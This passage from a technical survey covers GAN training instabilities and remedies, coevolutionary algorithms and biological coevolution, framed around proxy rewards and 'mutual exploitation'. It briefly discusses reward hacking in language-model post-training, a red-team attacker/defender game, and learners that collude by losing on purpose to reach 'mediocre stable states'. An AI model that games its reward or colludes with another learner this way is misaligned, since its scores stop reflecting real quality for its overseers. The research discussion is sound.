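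Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same behaviour in a GAN with two parameters. All the real data sit at zero, the generator outputs a single number, and the discriminator is a straight line through zero. When the generator's number is above or below zero, the line tilts and pushes it back. The line is steepest as the number reaches zero, so the number overshoots. Simultaneous updates spiral outward at any learning rate, and alternating updates keep circling.

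Two learners can therefore fail to settle even though each one improves against the other's current state. This doesn't fully explain mode collapse, because a generator with a single output can't lose variety. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) lists divergence, mode collapse and cycling as separate instabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that collapse can also occur because the discriminator is too weak to detect that modes are missing. A generator can also reach every mode and still lose variety within each, for example by drawing both cats and dogs but always the same cat. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) addresses this problem.

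### Anticipating the opponent and judging in packs

A common test of coverage uses images made of three handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. Researchers generate about 26,000 images and count how many combinations appear.

*Unrolling* makes the generator's update take the discriminator's reply into account. Metz and colleagues simulate several discriminator updates and calculate how the generator should change, given that its output affects those updates. The real discriminator then takes one ordinary step. In the two-number game with one simulated update, the first player expects $y$ to become $y + \eta x$, so it lowers $x(y+\eta x)$ instead of $xy$. Its update becomes

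$$x' = x - \eta(y + 2\eta x).$$

The pair now spirals inward, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the distance shrinks to about 60% of its starting value in 100 steps. If the first player used only the new value of $y$ and ignored its own influence on that value, the 2 would become a 1 and the pair would circle.

With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, ten simulated updates raised average coverage from 30.6 to 327.2 of the 1,000 combinations. The computation for each training step grows in proportion to the number of simulated updates. Metz and colleagues had to use small networks to create the problem, because reasonably sized ones covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling.

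*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) has the discriminator judge several images together, either all real or all generated. If half the real photographs show a cat and half show a dog, about half of the random real pairs contain one of each. A generator that makes only dogs never produces a mixed pair, so the discriminator can detect the lack of variety directly. This *packing* changes the GAN only by enlarging the discriminator's first layer.

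Packs of two raised coverage from 78.9 combinations to all 1,000 in each of ten runs. Metz and colleagues' larger networks had covered all 1,000 unaided, so results on this test depend heavily on the setup. With the quarter-size discriminator, packs of two reached 484.5 combinations and packs of four reached 667.4. Both beat ten steps of unrolling, although Lin and colleagues' ordinary GAN started higher than Metz and colleagues' did, at 78.5.

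### Separate learning rates and gradient penalties

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, gave the generator and discriminator different learning rates. They proved that, under certain assumptions, training converges to a local equilibrium if the generator changes slowly enough for the discriminator to keep up. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; a lower score means a closer match. On photographs of bedrooms, separate rates gave an FID of 9.5, compared with 20.5 for a single rate. The single-rate version also took five discriminator steps for each generator step, while the new version took one, so the learning rates weren't the only difference.

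The discriminator doesn't always need the higher learning rate, and in one group of experiments the generator had it. Heusel and colleagues explain that a learning rate doesn't directly measure how much one network's changes disturb the other.

Unequal learning rates don't make the two-number game converge. If the players use step sizes $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, each step multiplies the weighted distance $x^2/\eta_1 + y^2/\eta_2$ by $1 + \eta_1\eta_2$, which is still above 1. Mescheder and colleagues also found that separate rates didn't help their two-parameter GAN. The convergence proof doesn't apply there because it assumes the discriminator can settle on a best reply. In the two-number game, the second player can always gain by moving $y$ further whenever $x$ isn't zero.

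A *gradient penalty* limits how steeply the discriminator's score changes as the image changes. The version in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* pulls the steepness towards 1. Mescheder and colleagues found that this doesn't converge in their small GAN, and the likely reason is that a discriminator with a slope of 1 keeps pushing the generator even when its output is already right. A *zero-centred* penalty pulls the steepness towards 0 instead. In the two-number game, $y$ plays the part of the slope, and a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}y^2$ changes the second update to

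$$y' = y + \eta(x - \gamma y).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the distance falls to about 1% of its starting value in 100 steps. Mescheder and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, GANs with this penalty converge if they start close enough to an equilibrium. In their experiments, the penalty also kept training stable on all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while training without it quickly led to mode collapse.

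### Which remedies have held up

Zero-centred penalties have lasted best, but in a revised form. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied them either to real images only or to both real and generated images. They also compared the classic loss with a *relativistic* loss, which scores each generated image relative to a real one. The table shows how many of the 1,000 digit combinations each version covered.

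| Loss | Penalty on real images only | Penalty on real and generated images |
|---|---|---|
| classic | training diverged | 693 |
| relativistic | training diverged | 1,000 |

Penalising only the real images failed. In theory, training with this penalty converges near the equilibrium, but it starts far from there, and the discriminator's slope at the generated images grew out of control. Penalising both kinds of image fixed this, but the classic loss still missed 307 combinations, which is good evidence that instability and mode collapse are separate problems.

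Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the shape of the discriminator's boundary. Under the classic loss, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake. Comparing each generated image with a real one in effect keeps a boundary near every real image, so the generator can't leave out whole groups of them.

Their system, R3GAN, needs neither unrolling nor packing. It also drops a related trick from the image generator StyleGAN2, which gives its discriminator a measure of variety across a batch. R3GAN still reached an FID of 2.75 on photographs of faces, compared with StyleGAN2's 3.78. *GAS* (2025) uses R3GAN's loss to train a faster sampler for diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, and *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) follows the same recipe for its GAN baseline. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical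 history, lists zero-centred penalties and adding noise to the training samples as two ways to ensure convergence near an equilibrium.

*Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) proves that plain gradient updates can solve games like $V = xy$ if the two players' step sizes differ, vary over time and are sometimes negative. A negative step size moves a player backwards, so this method requires much more than giving one network a higher learning rate.

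### How far the analogy goes

A generator and a discriminator can't both benefit from a grading error, because their rewards are opposed. If the discriminator scores blurry images of cats too highly, the generator gains and the discriminator loses, so the discriminator's next updates work against the error. The discriminator also sees real images throughout training, which limits how far its grading can drift. CycleGAN's hidden signal arose between two translators that shared a loss, not between a translator and its discriminator.

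The outward spiral doesn't carry over to learners with one fixed, shared score $R(a,b)$ either. If both follow the exact gradient in small steps of size $\eta$, the score changes by about

$$\eta\left(\left\|\nabla_a R\right\|^2 + \left\|\nabla_b R\right\|^2\right),$$

which is never negative. Such a pair can't keep circling. The danger is that it settles at a high proxy score and low quality.

The problem of a moving target does carry over. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) adds a discriminator to the training of a chord-writing model so that musically unrealistic shortcuts lose reward. But the discriminator changes during training, so the reward for the same chords changes too, which makes training less stable. Loss of variety also carries over. For example, R-Zero's questioner narrowed to a few types of exercise.

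Update speeds matter in other pairs too, but updating the grader faster helps only if the updates contain accurate information. A GAN's discriminator gets that information from real images. Chen and Pan's shared judge also changed at every step, but it had no comparable source of information and became less accurate.

### What researchers have tried with language models

Some work on language models also uses unequal update speeds. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a reasoning model against a discriminator that has learned from expert examples. The discriminator takes several steps for each step of the model, because a single step would leave it undertrained and easier to exploit. The paper cites Heusel and colleagues on this point, although it varies the number of steps rather than the learning rate. Heusel and colleagues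 had tried separate learning rates on a network that generated a whole string of characters in one pass, but the gain was slight.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a language model against a discriminator that distinguishes the model's answers from human ones. For the first 20 steps, only the discriminator learns. After that, the discriminator's score counts only if the answer has passed a separate verifier. The discriminator also trains on stored answers from earlier steps, so that it doesn't forget them and training doesn't cycle. In the cats and dogs example, old pictures of dogs would keep the discriminator trained on dogs while the generator was making cats.

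Slowing one side's changes can help as well. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacker model that writes harmful requests and a defender that learns to handle them. Training was safer when the answers came from a slowly moving average of the model's weights rather than the latest weights. One explanation in the paper is that a model trained on its latest output overfits to recent changes.

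*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator against a model that scores reasoning steps. Its analysis shows that training converges with a regularisation term and *optimistic* updates, which use the previous gradient to predict the next one, much as unrolling predicts the other model's response. It is still unclear whether these methods keep training stable for large language models.

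None of these language-model projects describes using unrolling itself, packing or gradient penalties, though others may have tried them. Unrolling and gradient penalties are awkward to transfer to text, which consists of separate tokens. Unrolling relies on the discriminator's gradient passing back through the output to the generator, which works for an image but not for text. Simulating updates of a large model would also take a lot of computation. A gradient penalty would have to apply to the numerical representation of each token instead of the text. Packing should be easier, since a judge can read several answers at once. R-Quest already does something close to this when it compares each new question with eight others from the same batch, but its judge is frozen, whereas a packed discriminator keeps learning.

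## Coevolution in evolutionary computation and in biology

Researchers in *evolutionary computation* were setting two populations of learners against each other more than twenty years before GANs. An evolutionary program keeps many candidate designs, scores them, and fills the next generation with altered copies and mixtures of the best. Under *coevolution*, a design's score comes from contests with other designs that are also evolving. The designs can stop improving without any sign of it in the scores, and researchers spent much of the 1990s working out why.

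### Test cases that evolve

Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, searched for short *sorting networks*. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps such as "compare items 3 and 7, and swap them if they are out of order". For 16 items, the shortest hand-designed network at the time used 60 comparisons. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort anything, so a 16-item network can be fully checked with only $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ test sequences.

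Hillis evolved 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations on a grid where each mated with its neighbours. All of them began with the 32 comparisons that open most of the best known designs. A network's score was the share of sample lists that it sorted. The best result used 65 comparisons, no better than a design from 1962. The population had converged on a few decent solutions that couldn't improve without first getting worse. Most of the tests had also become useless, because nearly every surviving network passed them.

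Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each member of a second population, the "parasites", was a set of 10 to 20 lists and scored a point for every list that the network at its grid position failed to sort. If many networks shared a flaw, tests that exposed it spread, and the population could no longer settle on designs with that flaw. The best network now used 61 comparisons.

The parasites gain nothing from going easy on the networks. They also can't pose an impossible problem, since every list can be sorted, whereas R-Zero's questions aren't guaranteed to have answers. The evidence that coevolution itself caused the improvement is weaker than the result suggests. Hillis reports that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but gives only the best network from each method. He also tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but doesn't report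 how well that worked. Some of the improvement may have come from changing the tests, whether or not they evolved.

### How a teacher and a student can stop learning together

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, used an even simpler method. A small neural network with 3,980 weights, all initially zero, evaluated backgammon positions. In each generation, they made a challenger by adding small random changes to the current champion's weights. The two played pairs of games with the same dice rolls and the order of play reversed. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's, because replacing the champion outright would have given too much influence to weak challengers that won by luck.

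After 100,000 generations, the network won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program trained on the preferences of human experts. PUBEVAL took no part in the training, so it served as an outside evaluator. Pollack and Blair were surprised that such a crude method worked, because programs that learn by playing themselves had usually developed odd, brittle strategies.

To explain the usual failure, they describe learning as a game between a teacher, which looks for the student's weaknesses, and a student, which tries to avoid correction. If the teacher's reward rises and falls with the student's, the teacher does well by asking easy questions. If their rewards are opposed, the questions may be too hard to learn from. Letting the student play both parts keeps the difficulty about right, but learning can still stall. In noughts and crosses, a champion that can force a draw never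 loses its place, even if it knows only one way to play. If the rules forbid draws, the two players could get much the same result by taking turns losing on purpose.

Pollack and Blair call such outcomes *mediocre stable states*. These states are Nash equilibria of the learning game, but the student may be poor at the real task. Pollack and Blair also see them in schools, where a student who gets every answer right can reward an undemanding teacher with a good evaluation. That example comes close to mutual exploitation, because both sides score well and the student stops learning.

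In the same year, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack built a game to study these states. One population generated strings of zeros and ones, and two others tried to predict them. The generators earned points when "friendly" predictors guessed correctly and "hostile" predictors did not. With friendly predictors alone, a generator that produced only zeros would give both sides full marks, but the hostile predictors rule that out. Ficici and Pollack found that subtle changes to the rules determined whether the populations kept improving. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025), a paper on evolving opponents against each other, cites their work for two outcomes that designers still have to avoid, in which one side collapses or both stop innovating.

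### Why backgammon may be different

Pollack and Blair hypothesize that backgammon itself discourages mediocre stable states. It has no draws, and the dice force players into positions they would not have chosen, so a player can't confine the game to a few familiar lines. Early mistakes are also rarely decisive, which makes it hard to throw a game by playing the opening badly.

They measured how long games stay undecided by having the final network play itself, stopping at various points, and playing each position to the end 200 times with different dice rolls. While the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other, the chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%. A player in that range can still learn from its next move, because the move may change the result.

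These measurements show that backgammon has the property, but not that the property prevents collusion. Pollack and Blair did not test this, which would have required a second game or a version of backgammon in which early leads are decisive.

A different experiment supports their view that the opponent should improve with the learner. They changed the method so that champion and challenger each played the same third network. Learning was quick at first and then slowed against a weak network from generation 1,000, and it started very slowly against the strong one from generation 100,000. Learning worked better with the current champion as the third network than with any of the fixed opponents, probably because this kept the chance of winning near one half.

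The method was also sensitive to its settings. Pollack and Blair required challengers to win by larger margins as training went on. When they repeated the run ten times on the same schedule, only one of the ten players was competitive. When they instead raised the margin only after challengers began to succeed more than 15% of the time, all ten were competitive.

Pollack and Blair believed that their best players, which won about 45% of games against PUBEVAL, were close to the level of Gerald Tesauro's 1992 backgammon network. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, tested the 1992 networks against PUBEVAL and found that they were substantially better. This weakens the claim that coevolution accounts for most of the 1992 network's success. It does not affect the account of mediocre stable states, but it shows that a long record of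 beating one's own ancestors is weak evidence of a player's absolute strength.

### Telling progress from cycling

Two populations will each keep winning about half their contests whether they improve at the same rate or don't improve at all. Plotting scores over time therefore doesn't show which is happening, and Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call such plots "effectively meaningless".

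Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a better test in 1995, while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders. After a run ends, the experimenter takes the best pursuer from each generation and tests it against the best evader from that generation and every earlier one. The results form a triangular grid of light and dark cells called a CIAO plot ("current individual versus ancestral opponent"). If the pursuers have steadily improved, each beats old evaders more easily than recent ones, and the shading changes smoothly. If the populations keep returning to old strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, diagonal bands should appear.

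Real plots are rarely so clear. Cartlidge and Bullock examined 22 published examples, of which 8 showed progress, 4 showed none, and 10 had an irregular "tartan" pattern of blocks. None had regular bands. Some researchers had read the tartan pattern as evidence of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock evolved rock-paper-scissors players under three conditions to see what produces it.

| Players | Selection | What happened | Pattern |
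|---|---|---|---|
| three probabilities, one per move | yes | a regular cycle of about 40 generations | diagonal bands |
| small programs that react to the opponent | yes | an irregular cycle | tartan |
| the same small programs | none | random drift | tartan |

The last two plots differed, but nobody could reliably tell cycling from drift by looking at one. A record of particular events did distinguish them. In the irregular cycle, whenever the best player in one population relied on rock, the other population's best player soon switched to paper. Under random drift, the two populations' moves had no obvious relation. This check works well for rock-paper-scissors because the experimenter knows which events to look for. In a harder problem, someone would first have to work out which strategies are relevant.

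Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano's *master tournament*, developed for predator and prey robots, tests the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from every generation of the run, both earlier and later. It averages the results into one score for each individual. This makes it easier to pick the strongest individual, which may have appeared well before the end of the run. If three strategies beat each other in a circle, all three get the same average.

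Pollack and Blair had used a smaller version of this idea. Their champions improved almost steadily against three saved networks, yet games between champions sampled every 5,000 generations revealed cycles. The champion from generation 45,000 beat the one from 70,000, which beat the one from 85,000, which beat the one from 45,000. A learner can evidently make real progress even while it cycles in this way.

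Both the grid and the tournament draw every opponent from one run. They can show that a player has improved against that run's history, but a player from outside the run might beat every player in it. As with cross-play, the remedy is a test that doesn't depend on the evolved opponents, such as the test on zeros and ones for sorting networks.

### Old champions and rare victories

In 1997, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed several remedies for populations that forget or become too uniform. In lecture slides on their work, Hester describes one population as software and the other as test suites meant to break it.

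The *hall of fame* addresses forgetting. The system saves the best individual from each generation and tests new individuals against a sample of these old champions as well as current opponents. A player that always chooses rock can thrive while its opponents favour scissors, but it will lose to the saved players that chose paper. Replaying old examples to a GAN's discriminator serves the same purpose.

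*Competitive fitness sharing* protects individuals with unusual abilities. If $N_j$ individuals can beat opponent $j$, each of them gets $1/N_j$ of a point for doing so:

$$f_i = \sum_{j \,\text{beaten by}\, i} \frac{1}{N_j}.$$

Suppose nine programs pass tests A and B but fail C, and a tenth passes only C. Counting victories gives the nine 2 points each and the tenth 1, so the only program that can pass C will probably die out. With sharing, the nine get $\tfrac19 + \tfrac19 \approx 0.22$ points each and the tenth gets 1, so its ability survives long enough to combine with theirs. A third technique, *shared sampling*, saves computation by testing against a small, varied set of opponents.

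Rosin and Belew tested the techniques on Nim and three-dimensional noughts and crosses, running the experiments until a perfect player appeared. This standard is stricter than beating the other population, but it can be applied to few practical problems.

Evolving players against past champions or against each other does not guarantee a better result. In one comparison, agents evolved with a hall of fame of past champions progressed more steadily than agents evolved without one, but lost to them in direct matches. In the board game Othello, players evolved against random strategies have coped better with unfamiliar opponents than players evolved only against each other. Adding random opponents to a two-population system removed that disadvantage.

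### Parasites that do better by losing sometimes

A hall of fame can't help a population that loses every contest. Cartlidge and Bullock study this failure, which they call *disengagement*, in *Learning lessons from the common cold*. If every parasite beats every host, all the hosts have the same score and so do all the parasites. Selection then can't favor any individual over others in its population, and both populations drift.

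Their remedy takes its name from biology. A cold virus that left its host in bed would meet fewer new hosts, so milder strains can spread better. In an evolutionary program, *reduced virulence* gives a parasite the highest fitness when it wins most of its contests but not all of them. If $x$ is the share it wins and $v$ is the target, a suitable curve is

$$f(x) = \frac{2x}{v} - \frac{x^2}{v^2}.$$

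With $v = 0.75$, a parasite that wins three quarters of its contests has a fitness of 1. A parasite that wins all of them has a fitness of 0.89, the same as one that wins half. R-Zero's reward for questions that split the solver's answers has a similar peak.

Cartlidge and Bullock first tried this in a game that deliberately favoured the parasites. Each of 25 hosts had a string of 100 bits. Each of 25 parasites had two such strings and scored a one at every position where either string had a one. The player with more ones won. Without selection, hosts drift towards 50 ones and parasites towards 75.

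When parasites gained from every victory, both populations improved quickly and then disengaged. In a typical run, they were disengaged from about generation 75 to 450 and fell back to their drift levels. With the target win rate at three quarters, they stayed engaged, and the parasites ended up with more ones than parasites bred to win every time. When the parasites were given a third string, ordinary parasites disengaged immediately and never recovered, while every run with reduced virulence stayed engaged.

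In the second test, which was closer to Hillis's, networks of 45 comparisons had to sort 13 items. On average over 30 runs, reduced virulence clearly helped when each population had 25 members, helped less with 50, and helped least with 100. This fits the explanation, since a small population is more likely to lose every contest. But Cartlidge and Bullock didn't measure disengagement in these runs, and they describe the results as suggestive rather than conclusive.

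However, a parasite with a fixed target never competes at full strength. Cartlidge and Bullock suspect that this kept the hosts in the first game from reaching a perfect string. In *Caring versus Sharing* (2003), they also warn that drift can quickly ruin a population that was close to perfect, so removing the limit is also risky. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) adjusts $v$ continuously as the balance between the populations changes. This was more efficient than a fixed target on sorting networks and maze navigation.

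### Arms races between species

Biologists had studied these patterns before programmers reproduced them. In 1973, Leigh Van Valen found that a species' chance of extinction did not fall as its group got older. To explain this, Van Valen proposed that every improvement in one species makes life harder for others, which then adapt. The idea became known as the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place. *Digital Red Queen* (2026), which uses language models to evolve competing agents, borrows the name and the point that nature has no fixed fitness landscape.

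Cycles occur in nature too. Male side-blotched lizards have three mating strategies, marked by throat colour. Orange males overpower blue ones and take their females. Yellow males sneak past orange ones, whose territories are too large to guard well. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow ones away. Each type does well when the type it beats is common.

Biologists can occasionally test a species against earlier generations of its opponent. In 2007, Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues hatched water fleas from eggs buried in layers of pond mud and exposed them to parasites from the same layers and from those above and below. Parasites infected hosts from their own time better than hosts from earlier or later layers. This suggests that the parasites had kept adapting to their current hosts without becoming better at infecting water fleas in general.

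### Fisher's runaway process

Two traits can drive each other's evolution without a conflict of interest. In the early twentieth century, the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher described how this can happen with a male ornament and the female preference for it. Suppose some females prefer males with longer tails. Their sons tend to inherit long tails from their fathers, and their daughters tend to inherit the preference from their mothers. Sons and daughters may also carry genes for the trait they don't show. Over time, genes for long tails and genes for preferring them come to occur in the same individuals. When long-tailed males leave more offspring, they also spread the preference, which increases the advantage of a long tail.

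Russell Lande turned this into a quantitative model in 1981. Let $\bar z$ be the average tail length and $\bar y$ the average preference. Let $G$ be the genetic variance in tail length and $B$ the genetic covariance between tail and preference. If selection acts on males with strength $\beta$, and a female's preference doesn't affect her own survival or fertility, then the changes in one generation are

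$$\Delta \bar z = \tfrac12 G\beta, \qquad \Delta \bar y = \tfrac12 B\beta.$$

The factors of one half appear because only males have the tail. The main idea is in the second equation, where the preference changes even though nothing selects for it directly. Similarly, Chen and Pan's shared judge changed as a by-product of training the model to draw.

Two forces determine $\beta$. Females favour longer tails, and survival favours a length $\theta$. In a simplified form,

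$$\beta = a\bar y - c(\bar z - \theta),$$

where $a$ and $c$ are the strengths of the two forces. They balance wherever $a\bar y = c(\bar z - \theta)$, which is a whole line of combinations, from short tails with a weak preference to long tails with a strong one. To see whether a population that leaves the line will return, put the two changes into the formula for $\beta$:

$$\Delta\beta = a\,\Delta\bar y - c\,\Delta\bar z = \tfrac12\,(aB - cG)\,\beta.$$

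If $aB$ is smaller than $cG$, the imbalance shrinks and the population settles on the line. If $aB$ is larger, the imbalance grows each generation and the tail and preference run away together. With $a = 0.2$, $c = 0.05$ and $G = 1$, a covariance $B$ of 0.2 makes the imbalance shrink by 0.5% per generation. A covariance of 0.4 makes it grow by 1.5% per generation, so it doubles about every 47 generations.

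The model puts no limit on tail growth, but a real tail can't grow forever. It also assumes that being choosy doesn't reduce a female's survival or fertility. Later work showed that even a small reduction replaces the line of equilibria with a single equilibrium, at which the exaggerated preference disappears. In 1991, Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee showed that the preference can persist despite this reduction if mutations more often shorten an ornament than lengthen it, because choosy females then continue to gain from their choice.

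The best evidence for the genetic link comes from breeding experiments. Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo bred stalk-eyed flies for 13 generations, selecting males for either long or short eye span and leaving the females unselected. Females in the short line came to prefer males with short spans. Their preference must therefore have changed along with the male trait, much as Lande's second equation predicts.

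Elsewhere the link is often weak. Michael Greenfield and colleagues combined the available estimates in 2014 and concluded that genetic correlations between traits and preferences were rare and generally small. Even a strong correlation doesn't prove that a runaway occurred, because it would also arise if females preferred ornaments that indicate healthy fathers. Choosy females would again have ornamented sons. The genetic coupling that Fisher described exists in some species, but it is much less certain how many extravagant ornaments a runaway produced.

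### Rewards for each partner

In a *mutualism*, two species benefit each other, and the puzzle is why neither takes the benefit without giving anything in return. Rhizobia are bacteria that live in nodules, small swellings on the roots of soybeans and other legumes. They convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with sugars. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could otherwise use to reproduce.

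Several strains usually live on one plant. Suppose $n$ strains share it equally, fixing nitrogen costs a strain $c$, and the healthier plant returns a total benefit of $g$ to all its bacteria. A strain that fixes nitrogen gets back only $g/n$ of that, so fixing pays only if $g/n > c$. With ten strains, the benefit has to be more than ten times the cost. If the plant also gives a nodule an extra $s$ when that nodule supplies nitrogen, the condition becomes

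$$\frac{g}{n} + s > c,$$

which can hold however many strains there are. Counterfactual credit is an attempt to give the members of a team a separate reward of this kind.

In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether soybeans do this. They took one cooperative strain of bacteria and stopped some of the bacteria from fixing nitrogen by replacing the nitrogen around the roots with argon. They used a single strain because a helpful strain and a naturally unhelpful one also differ in other ways, which would have made a comparison ambiguous. They applied the treatment to whole plants, to one half of a divided root system, and to single nodules. The last two versions are the most informative, because the same plant has both working and non-working partners and can treat them differently.

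Bacteria that could not fix nitrogen reproduced about half as much as those that could. Measurements of the nodules suggested that the host plant might limit the bacteria's reproduction by reducing their oxygen supply. Kiers and colleagues called this a *host sanction* and argued that it would keep cheating strains from taking over.

Few people dispute that the plants treated the nodules differently, but there is disagreement about why. Glen Weyl, Megan Frederickson and colleagues proposed in 2010 that no special punishment is needed to explain it. Plants generally put more resources into parts that bring in more, so a nodule that supplies no nitrogen would get less even if no rhizobium had ever cheated. They concluded that the published data fitted this account better than costly punishment. Both accounts can explain why cooperation lasts, because the consequence for the bacteria is the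 same. The accounts differ on whether cheating shaped the plant's response.

Cheating may also be less common than the theory assumed. In 2012, Maren Friesen compared published measurements and found that strains that helped their plants more tended to do better themselves. That could mean that sanctions work or that there was never much conflict. Sanctions also depend on which other strains are available. In 2021, Annet Westhoek and colleagues found that pea plants cut support for a mediocre strain when a better one was present on the same roots, but not when the mediocre strain was the best available. A plant that compares its partners in this way is unlikely to punish a cheat if the others are no better.

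### Where the comparison with trained systems breaks

In all the earlier cases, somebody wanted something that the score failed to capture. A reward model is a proxy for correct answers, and a cycle loss is a proxy for a good map. Natural selection isn't a proxy for anything, so if genes for long tails spread because females prefer long tails, there is no intended goal that selection has failed to capture. Runaway selection may lower the survival of males, and a biologist may reasonably measure that, but survival is then the biologist's criterion. In the notation of the first section, natural selection has something like $R$ but no $U$, so the definition of mutual exploitation can't apply.

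Pollack and Blair make nearly the same point in a footnote. Their learning game includes an outside environment that measures how good the student really is, but they say a general theory of evolution doesn't need one. The word "cheat" needs similar care, because a rhizobium that fixes no nitrogen is a bad partner for the plant but hasn't broken any rule.

Two mechanisms carry over to learning systems. A preference can change without being selected itself if it covaries with a trait that is selected, and separate rewards can sustain a contribution that a shared reward would not. Whether either outcome is good depends on a purpose set from outside the process, such as Hillis's goal of finding short networks that sort correctly.

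In 2007, Kiers and colleagues took six soybean varieties that spanned about sixty years of breeding and grew them with mixtures of good and poor rhizobia. The newer varieties coped less well with the poor strains, probably because breeders had chosen plants for their yield in fertile soil, where a plant can get nitrogen without help and loses little by feeding useless partners.
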